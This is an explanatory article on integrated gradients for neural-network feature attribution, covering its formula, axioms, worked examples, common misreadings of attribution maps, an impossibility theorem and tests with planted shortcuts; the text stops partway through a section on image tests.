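# Misreading integrated gradients: how feature attributions mislead the people who use them, and how to check them

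## What integrated gradients computes and what readers conclude from it

Integrated gradients divides a neural network's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Each feature gets a number, its attribution, which can be positive or negative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on two image models, two language models and a model that predicts the activity of molecules. It is popular partly because it needs only repeated calls to the gradient operation, which every major deep-learning library provides.

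Most people see the attributions displayed as an attribution map, a coloured overlay that is brighter where attributions are larger. Many think the map shows what the network uses, and some treat it as a reason to trust the network. Whether the attributions support either conclusion depends first on how the method defines them.

### Slopes, and why they can vanish

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat. The gradient of the function at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. A feature's slope is the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount and the others stayed the same.

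In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, and they are the same everywhere. Practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. The obvious counterpart for a network is the gradient times the feature value, but this breaks down on a function as small as

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. So F equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so an attribution based on the slope there gives x no credit.

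The outputs of real networks flatten out in much the same way. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, brightens a photograph of a fireboat step by step from black. The network's probability for "fireboat" levels off once the picture reaches about 60% of full brightness, and the probability ends at about 40%. Slopes from that flat stretch carry little information about how the probability reached that level.

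### The formula

Integrated gradients therefore collects slopes from the whole way between the actual input and a reference input, the baseline. For feature number i, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The expression in square brackets is the slope of F with respect to feature i at a point on that line, and the integral averages this slope over the whole line. The factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. The attribution for feature i is therefore its change multiplied by its average slope, where the average is taken as all the features change together.

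The attributions depend on the baseline, which is usually a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, defaults to zero when the user supplies no baseline, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum. The user picks a number of steps m, and the program makes m evenly spaced blends, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance:

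IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By default, Captum uses 50 steps and a more refined rule for placing and weighting the points.

### Completeness and the other axioms

The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from calculus. If g(α) is the output at the blend α, then by the chain rule, g's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times its distance. Integrating that sum from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's attribution.

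Completeness means that the attributions sum to the change in the model's output, so the attribution in the ReLU example must be 1, the amount the output rises. Between 0 and 2 the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) prints 2 for the same example, which cannot be right. Programmers can also use completeness to check whether they have used enough steps to approximate the integral. Google Cloud's help page *improving explanations* recommends adjusting the settings when the error in the sum exceeds 0.05.

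Why choose a method by its mathematical properties at all? Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, or from damage that the experiment itself does to the input. So they set down axioms that a method ought to satisfy. Besides completeness these are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (The word has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a medical test.) The plain gradient fails here, as the ReLU example shows, while completeness guarantees it.
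- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not mathematically depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never alters the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

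The formula predates deep learning. Economists know it as the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which divides the cost of a joint project among the participants who demand it. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies their list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work produced counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods.

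### A worked example

Suppose a toy network with two features computes F(a, b) = 2a + ab, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 2). The output is 0 at the baseline and 2 + 2 = 4 at the input, so the attributions for a and b must sum to 4. The slope with respect to a is 2 + b, and the slope with respect to b is a.

| Fraction of the way (α) | Blend (a, b) | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|
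| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |

Along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope for a averages 3 and a changes by 1, so its attribution is 3. The slope for b averages ½ and b changes by 2, so its attribution is 1. The attributions sum to 4, the total change in the output, as completeness requires.

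Because integrated gradients satisfies linearity, the 3 attributed to a can be worked out term by term. The term 2a contributes 2 units, all of which go to a. The term ab contributes 2 more, which exist only because both features are present, and the method splits them evenly between a and b. Multiplying each feature's gradient by its value would instead give 4 to a and 2 to b, a total of 6 for an output of 4.

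The approximate sum converges quickly here. With four steps (the last four rows of the table), it gives 3.25 and 1.25, which total half a unit too much. With 50 steps, it gives 3.02 and 1.02, which total 1% too much.

### From numbers to a map

The way a map displays attributions affects what people conclude from it. The image classifier in the TensorFlow tutorial takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so one prediction yields 150,528 attributions. To draw a map, a program first combines each pixel's three attributions into one number. The tutorial's code adds their absolute values, so a pixel that lowered the probability can look as bright as one that raised it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they mapped retinal photographs for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, showing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. In their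 example, the interior of each lesion was negative and its edge positive, and they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary.

For text, a network turns each word into a list of numbers, and a program usually sums the attributions over that list to get one score per word, which it shows as a colour. For tables, a bar chart is enough. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* uses one to show how much each column moved a network's prediction of the length of a bicycle ride, in time, away from a baseline. For molecules, the colours go on atoms and bonds. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, bonded pairs of atoms account for 46% of the predicted activity, and all other pairs for −3%. Each of these pictures concerns a single prediction.

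The literature documents developers better than other readers of attributions, and strange attributions can help them find flaws in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although their neighbours differed. They inspected the network's architecture and found a flaw that made those atoms contribute identically.

The same researchers also intended the maps for clinicians. They expected retina specialists to use them to build trust in predictions, decide borderline cases and get ideas for further testing. *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis* (Parra, Ojeda and colleagues, 2021) uses attributions to score the trustworthiness of networks that detect ocular toxoplasmosis, a parasitic eye infection. An ophthalmologist outlined the lesions in each photograph, and a prediction counted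 as trustworthy if attributions were significantly higher inside the outlines than outside.

An auditor checking a credit model for discrimination might read the same kind of bar chart, and so might a rejected applicant. The chart can matter a great deal to these readers, who usually have no access to the network itself.

### Five conclusions

What readers conclude from a map generally falls under one or more of these headings:

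1. The model relies on this feature: when "charles" lights up in the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", a reader concludes that the name helps to trigger the classifier's prediction of a yes-or-no question.
2. The model does not rely on the features that stay dark: when the water jets of the fireboat glow and the hull is dim, a reader concludes that the hull played no part.
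3. Changing the feature would change the output as the number suggests: since a has an attribution of 3 in the worked example, a reader expects that setting a back to 0 would lower the output from 4 to 1.
4. The feature matters in the world: when the edge of a retinal lesion lights up, an eye specialist concludes that the edges of lesions carry information about how severe the disease is.
5. The prediction is sound because the map looks sensible: when the brightest pixels lie on the lesions, a doctor accepts the diagnosis.

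Here, a model "relies on" a feature if its output changes when someone changes that feature and holds the others fixed. Anyone who can run the model can test this. Whether the edges of lesions indicate severe disease is a separate question about eyes, and its answer doesn't depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, make a related distinction between an attribution, which splits up one prediction, and a causal effect, which is how the prediction would respond to an outside intervention on a feature.

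The companies that distribute the method encourage several of these readings. Google Cloud lists finding and removing "less important" features as an advantage of attributions. The TensorFlow tutorial tells developers to check whether the highlighted features match their intuition and, if they don't, to suspect a bug, a problem with the data or overfitting.

### Faithful and plausible

A map is plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, and faithful if it correctly reflects what the model relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language models, criticizes researchers for often confusing the two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful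 explanation may be the worst case.

They also invented a system to show how much the two can differ. Its map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps of content words more convincing, so they accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. The maps help users even though what they highlight has nothing to do with how the model reached its output, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness.

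They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the map. Anyone who already knew what the model relied on would not need the map, and comparing it with a human's answer only measures how well it fits human expectations. Parra and colleagues' trust score is this kind of comparison, since it measures how much the map overlaps with a doctor's outlines. Among their three networks, the simplest had the weakest diagnostic results and by far the highest trust score.

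Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies to judge whether a map is faithful to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the verdict can vary with the task and the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated set of interventions on the input, and if training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Under this definition, faithfulness is relative to the chosen interventions and tolerance. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because they expected that a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found.

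The gap between the two properties also appears when developers train a network to produce better-looking maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. They then trained some networks to keep their attributions on the clothing. Agreement between map and object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything except the clothing masked out raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, with the clearest gains where masking could remove the shortcut. The pictures were artificial and the training used plain gradients, so the figures do not apply to integrated gradients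 in a clinic.

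## What the mathematics does and does not support

Four of the five conclusions can be tested on functions small enough to work out by hand. The attributions below are exact, so the problems do not come from bad training or too few integration steps. The remaining conclusion, that a prediction is sound because its map looks sensible, depends on how people react to maps, so algebra cannot settle it.

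### A bright feature that makes no difference

A non-zero attribution proves that the model's output responds to the feature somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input, but not necessarily at the input itself. A reader who concludes from a large attribution that the model relies on the feature is therefore only partly justified.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with F(a, b) = a × ReLU(1 − b), where a is income and b is debt, each in some convenient unit. Income raises the score while debt is below 1, and at any higher debt the score is 0. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 2 therefore scores 0. With a baseline of (0, 0), debt is below 1 on the first half of the line to this applicant. The slope for income falls from 1 to 0 over that half and stays at 0 over the second, so it averages ¼. Income gets +¼ and debt gets −¼, which correctly sum to 0. The bar chart shows income as raising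 the applicant's score, although with this debt the score would be 0 at any income.

In an image model, the blends are dimmed copies of the photograph. The attribution averages the network's response over all of them, including many that no user would submit.

### A dark feature that decides the output

The worked example F = 2a + ab, at the input (1, 2), gave 3 to a and 1 to b with the baseline (0, 0). If a user instead chooses the baseline (1, 0), a does not change between the baseline and the input, so its attribution is 0 whatever its slope. The slope for b is 1 all along the line and b changes by 2, so b gets 2. The attributions add up to 2, which matches the output's rise from 2 to 4, so completeness holds. Setting a to 0 would take the output from 4 to 0, but a reader of the chart would conclude that a played no part.

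When the baseline is black, integrated gradients assigns every black pixel an attribution of exactly 0, whatever the network, because the pixel already matches the baseline. Even if a network recognizes black cats by their colour, the attribution map will leave the cat dark. A dim fireboat hull in the map could therefore mean that the network ignored the hull or that the hull is black.

The same problem is harder to see in tabular data. Analysts often rescale columns so that 0 stands for the average, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) did for the experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. With a zero baseline, income then gets no attribution for an applicant with an average income, even if the model relies heavily on income.

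### Size and direction

With the zero baseline, a has an attribution of 3, but setting it to 0 lowers the output by 4. Setting b to 0 lowers the output by 2, although b has an attribution of only 1. The two drops total 6, more than the whole output, because the term ab is 0 when either feature is 0, so both drops include it. Attributions must sum to 4, so they cannot match both drops.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) illustrate this overlap with a family. The child would not exist without the father, so a test that removes him gives him all the credit, and the same test would also give the mother all the credit. They see this as a reason not to judge attribution maps by removing features. But the child does depend on each parent, and someone who asks whether a model relies on a feature wants to know about that kind of dependence. Dividing credit among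 features is a different task from measuring reliance on each one, and when features interact, no single set of numbers can do both.

The two agree when the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. A feature's attribution then equals the change in output when only that feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value. In a linear model, for example, this is the feature's weight times the change in its value.

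Even in an additive model, a feature's attribution measures only the effect of moving that feature from its baseline value to its input value. Suppose F(x) = 3x − x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output goes from 0 to 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. But raising x to 2.5 lowers the output to 1.25, and reducing x to 1.5 raises it to 2.25, the function's maximum, so a reader who takes the positive attribution to mean that increasing x would raise the output is wrong. The slope is 3 at the baseline and −1 at the input, and the attribution is the average slope between them multiplied by the change in x. If the input is 3 instead, the output is 0 again, so x gets an attribution of 0 although the slope there is −3. Any other complete method would give the same attributions, because completeness alone determines them when there is only one feature.

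This matters for recourse, which is advice to people on how to change a decision about them. Suppose x measures how much an applicant already borrows, and the lender's model rewards some borrowing but penalizes heavy borrowing. A chart that shows borrowing as a point in the applicant's favor could lead them to borrow more and weaken the application. Good advice depends on what the model would output for slightly different versions of this applicant, which a comparison with an applicant who borrows nothing does not show.

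A negative attribution can also mislead, even in a linear model. If higher income always raises the score and the baseline is the average income, everyone who earns less than average gets a negative attribution for income, even though earning more would raise their score. To tell whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score, the reader has to know whether its value is above or below the baseline, which attribution charts rarely show.

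### Features that carry no information about the label

When an attribution map highlights the edges of retinal lesions, an eye specialist may conclude that those edges carry information about the disease. That conclusion can be wrong even when the model is perfectly accurate and relies on the highlighted feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give an example with two features. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the same noise alone, x₂ = η. A model that uses only x₂ cannot do better than chance. A model that uses only x₁ does better, but the noise causes errors. The model x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and recovers the label exactly.

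Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it has no statistical relation to the label but improves predictions by letting the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose the label is 1 and the noise is −3. Then x₁ is −2, x₂ is −3 and the output is −2 + 3 = 1, which is correct. With a zero baseline, x₁ gets an attribution of −2 and x₂ gets +3. The correct output therefore seems to come entirely from x₂, which is pure noise, and in spite of x₁, the only feature with any information about the label.

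(For integrated gradients, Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared feature values, which does not follow from the definition. The correct attribution in a linear model is the weight times the change. Their conclusion survives the correction, since x₂ gets a non-zero attribution whenever it differs from its baseline.)

They also analyze the case where the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The best linear classifier then gives x₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large, the weight on x₂ is −2.4 times the weight on x₁. Keeping only the features with the largest weights would therefore not remove the suppressor. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which makes the attributions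 of x₂ smaller than those of x₁ when averaged over many inputs. On a single input the order can still reverse, as it does above.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age. Age then gets an attribution, and a doctor could mistake it for a risk factor. A model of photographs can correct for lighting or weather in the same way.

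By the definition used here, the model relies on the suppressor x₂, because changing x₂ while x₁ stays fixed changes the output. The attribution correctly reflects this reliance, and the mistake is to infer that the real-world outcome also depends on x₂. Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether it makes sense to say that such a model "uses" x₂ at all, since its output is statistically independent of x₂. The disagreement arises because x₂ can change in two ways. Editing x₂ alone in the data file changes the output, whereas increasing the noise itself raises x₁ and x₂ together and doesn't change the output.

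Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. Integrated gradients lacks it, and so do the plain gradient, SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input). Scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output satisfies the property in the examples above, where x₂ scores zero because the noise is unrelated to z. Some brain-imaging studies already use this covariance method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* both use it to convert a linear model's weights before interpreting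 them.

The property is too strict as a general standard. Suppose the label is whether two fair coins land the same way up. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, so a method with the property would have to mark both as unimportant, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues limit their analysis to a linear problem and leave such interactions to later work. The specialist's inference still fails, because one counterexample, even a linear one, is enough to show that an attribution does not by itself imply a relation between a feature and the label.

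### Mistaking attributions for causes

Suppressors also undermine several causal readings of attributions, which Haufe and colleagues group by purpose. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives a large attribution to an applicant's sex may suspect discrimination. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be using it to subtract differences between the sexes from another feature, so that its output no longer varies with sex. The attribution alone does not distinguish these cases, and in the second, removing sex as a feature could make the model less fair.

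A developer may be looking for a confounder, a variable that influences both the label and the other inputs, such as the image watermarks Wilming and colleagues mention. A model that relies on a confounder may do badly on new data where the confounder is absent, whereas a suppressor can be a legitimate correction. Attribution methods highlight both. The same ambiguity limits scientific discovery, because a gene with a high attribution may be involved in a disease, or the model may need it only to remove irrelevant variation from another measurement.

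Using an attribution to change the real outcome, and not just the model's prediction of it, requires the even stronger assumption that the input affects that outcome. Raising the salary entered on a loan application may raise the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay, without making repayment more likely. In medicine, a model may detect a genetic condition from behaviour that the condition causes. Treating the behaviour would then change the model's output but not the condition.

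Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. They say that gradient-based attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often. They add that most attribution methods assume at some point that features are independent. Real features are usually correlated, so changing one while holding the rest fixed can produce a patient or an applicant who could not exist. This change is a fair test of what the model relies on, but a poor guide to what would happen if the feature changed in reality.

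### The impossibility theorem

Each counterexample so far uses a function the reader can see. In practice, the user knows only the attributions and wants to infer how the model behaves near a given input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large group of methods and models, such inferences are not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

Later writers do not always report this accurately. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem contains no such conflict. Integrated gradients satisfies both of the requirements it names, and they are part of the reason why the guarantee fails. Its premises are these:

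- The method is complete. (Integrated gradients can fail this if the function lacks a slope along a whole stretch of the line, a gap in the original proof that later authors pointed out.)
- The method is linear in a narrow sense: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature gets what the method would give it for its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
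- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Whatever a model does near the input, the class must also contain models that do the same there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLUs can do this at quite modest sizes.

Two functions of a single feature show why the guarantee fails. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know whether a slightly larger x would raise the output. Let F(x) = x, and let G(x) equal 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x from there on. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though a slightly larger x would raise F and lower G.

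Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, the model class contains a function that has both. Constructing it only requires bending the function somewhere between the region of interest and the baseline until the total matches the chosen attribution. With many features, the function is a sum of one such function per feature, and the two premises about the method then determine every attribution.

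The phrase "no better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user adopts some rule for turning attributions into a verdict on whether raising the feature raises the output. The rule may use a coin toss. Its specificity is the chance that it accepts this hypothesis when the hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the chance that it rejects the hypothesis when the specified alternative is true. (These are the medical senses of the words.) Both figures refer to the model on which the rule performs worst. The theorem is that

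specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

F and G have the same attribution, so the rule must reject the hypothesis for both with the same probability p. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so the two sum to at most 1. Guessing already reaches this limit, since a fair coin has specificity ½ and sensitivity ½, and a rule that always rejects has specificity 0 and sensitivity 1.

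The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class, but it does not imply that users will be wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that classical statistics sets the same standard, since a test with a 5% error rate must stay within that rate in every case the hypothesis allows.

They apply the result to three tasks:

- Local sensitivity: does a tiny change in the feature noticeably change the output?
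- Recourse: would raising or lowering the feature within some range increase the output more, on average?
- Spurious features: does the output change at all when a feature that ought not to matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray, changes?

For the first of these, the plain gradient succeeds completely if the change is small enough, which reverses the comparison that motivated integrated gradients. In the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is 0. This correctly indicates that a slightly different x would not change the output, although it explains poorly how the output came to be 1.

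SHAP meets the same two conditions on the method, so the theorem covers it too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took SHAP-type values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that values near zero cannot establish this on their own, though it does not show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any particular rule.

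### Possible models and typical ones

One can object that a proof about all possible models is weak evidence about the ones people train. The builder of G chose its bend to fool the user, which people training ordinary models don't try to do. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves open whether real data and training methods favour functions with more informative attributions.

The awkward functions need only a bend or two outside the region of interest, though, and there are infinitely many of them. They remain even if very steep functions are forbidden, because the result still holds with a fixed upper bound on steepness.

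Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, using the simple functions axⁿ − x at x = 1. They draw a at random from a standard normal distribution and find that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. However, their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline values average to zero. Together with their stated condition, this rules out a single baseline point, so the result applies to methods that average over many baselines. For integrated gradients with a single baseline of 0, the same calculation gives a wrong sign 15% of the time when n = 2 and 24% when n = 4. Errors are therefore common in this family in both cases, even though nobody designed the functions to mislead, but a function with one adjustable number is much simpler than a trained network.

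Their experiments come closer. They used five tables (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three standard image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each, they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, holding the others fixed. The outputs gave the true answers for recourse and for spurious features. They then tried 40 cut-offs for turning an attribution into a verdict and compared the verdicts with those answers.

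Integrated gradients and SHAP stayed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. Every method was close to random guessing on images.

These results show that the failure occurs in networks trained in the ordinary way, which answers the simplest form of the objection. But some of the failure comes from how the experiment used the attributions. For recourse, the rule was to raise a feature if its attribution exceeded the cut-off. One of the two baselines for integrated gradients was zero, which represented the average after rescaling. As the income example shows, this baseline flips the sign of the attribution for every feature below average, so the rule could go wrong even on a linear model. The other baseline was the minimum of each feature,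 which cannot cause this flip. It generally did better, though Bilodeau and colleagues report that its results were also often close to chance.

The image experiments tested single pixels, ten at a time. People read attribution maps by region, so a small change to one pixel provides little evidence about the map as they use it. The spurious-feature task tested whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes, and it also didn't involve planted shortcuts.

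Anyone who uses integrated gradients to infer how a model behaves near an input needs a further reason to trust the inference, such as knowing that the model is nearly linear. Without one, they can find out more directly by changing a feature and running the model again.

### Stating the baseline

Much of the trouble above comes from the choice of baseline, and a defender of integrated gradients can reply that this is how the method ought to work. An attribution divides up a difference between two outputs, so a different baseline means a different difference to divide. The worked example, F = 2a + ab at the input (1, 2), gives these results for three baselines:

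| Baseline (a, b) | Output at baseline | Difference to divide | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The last row is also an intervention test, because its baseline differs from the input only in a. By completeness, a's attribution is therefore the whole change in the output, 4, which is the same change you get by setting a to 0 and leaving b alone.

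Sarpong and Commey defend baseline dependence on these grounds. They count it as a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. Otherwise they call it "the correct behaviour". This defence works against the complaint that two maps of the same prediction disagree, but it helps less with the other misreadings. Income gets +¼ in the lender's chart even when the caption includes the baseline of no income and no debt. A reader who knows the baseline still cannot tell from a +2 which way the output will move next.

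Cui and Fan argue that most researchers have ignored the baseline. They point out that multiplying the gradient by the input is integrated gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero, so people who use that simpler method are using a baseline without knowing it. They think any attribution should be read as explaining a difference between two outputs by a difference between two inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients with the advice to choose a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, so that the attributions could be read as explaining the output itself. Cui and Fan also dispute this advice, arguing that the two requirements often conflict. Their example is DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and outputs the coordinates of a box around each. Given a completely black image, it still outputs boxes with nonzero coordinates.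 Cui and Fan suggest that people overlooked the conflict because they mainly used the method on classifiers, whose final step pushes most probabilities close to zero. They recommend choosing the baseline from the inputs alone, accepting whatever output it gives, and explaining the difference between that output and the output for the actual input.

Their paper is a preprint submitted for publication. The criticism holds for outputs such as coordinates. For a classifier that gives a black image a probability near zero, the older advice remains convenient, since the difference and the output are then almost the same. Cui and Fan prefer an all-black baseline for images, arguing that people and models both treat black as the absence of content. With that baseline, the pixels of the black cat again cannot receive any attribution.

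Their proposal for judging maps is harder to accept. They would measure only the completeness error and drop tests that remove features or compare maps with human judgement. But every misleading example in this section has a completeness error of zero. In the first row of the table, giving all 4 units to b and none to a would also have an error of zero.

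## Tests on models whose behaviour is known in advance

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Later researchers got around this by training or building models to rely on known features. They confirm that the model uses those features, then check whether integrated gradients gives those features the largest attributions.

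A map fails this check if it misses a feature that the model relies on or highlights one that the model ignores. A miss could lead an auditor to clear a model that uses a shortcut, and a false highlight could lead a developer to investigate a problem that doesn't exist. Misses are easier to demonstrate, because it takes much less work to show that a model relies on one planted feature than to show that it ignores all the others.

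### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three collections of English text: short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented new words and enlarged each collection by 20% with texts whose labels depended only on those words. They used three kinds of shortcut:

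- Single word: one invented word gives away the label.
- Word in context: the word gives away the label only if another invented word is also present.
- Ordered pair: two invented words are present, and their order gives away the label.

They then trained two kinds of network, BERT (a language model from Google) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text word by word). To check that the networks relied on the shortcuts, they used test texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Every network trained with a shortcut got at least 99.7% of these right, while networks trained on the original texts got 50%, the same as guessing.

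The main measure is precision. For a single-word shortcut, precision is how often the planted word ranks first. For the other shortcuts, which use two planted words, it is the share of the top two places that those words fill. The table shows results for BERT, averaged here over the three collections.

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
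| Integrated gradients, padding-token baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, best setting | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Size of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

BERT uses the padding token to fill up short texts and the mask token to hide words during training. With a zero baseline, Captum's default, integrated gradients usually failed to rank the planted word first, although that word alone decided the label. The plain gradient almost always ranked it first. Some researchers had dismissed this version of the gradient because it has no sign and so cannot show which label a word favours.

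The order was reversed on the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored between 0.99 and 1 on single words and between 0.67 and 0.95 on the two-word shortcuts, where the plain gradient scored only about 0.5. A good result on one architecture is therefore little reason to trust the method on another.

With a zero baseline on BERT, integrated gradients scored the same as gradient times input in all nine tests, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 changed nothing. This is probably because BERT first rescales each word's vector to a standard size, so scaling down the whole vector barely affects the rest of the network. Averaging the gradients over the scaled-down copies then ranks the words the same way as the gradient at the actual input.

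These failures are misses, in which a planted word drops out of the top places. Another word takes its place, but the experiment doesn't establish that the network ignores that word. Bastings and colleagues also trained each network only once, so the exact figures could change if the networks were trained again.

### Backgrounds and stickers planted in images

Integrated gradients did better when the shortcut filled most of the picture. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs. The network labelled 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as the animal paired with them in training, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

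They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and was close to 0 for random maps. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, the highest of 15 methods. The plain gradient scored 0.62, LIME 0.59 and a squared version of SmoothGrad 0.06.

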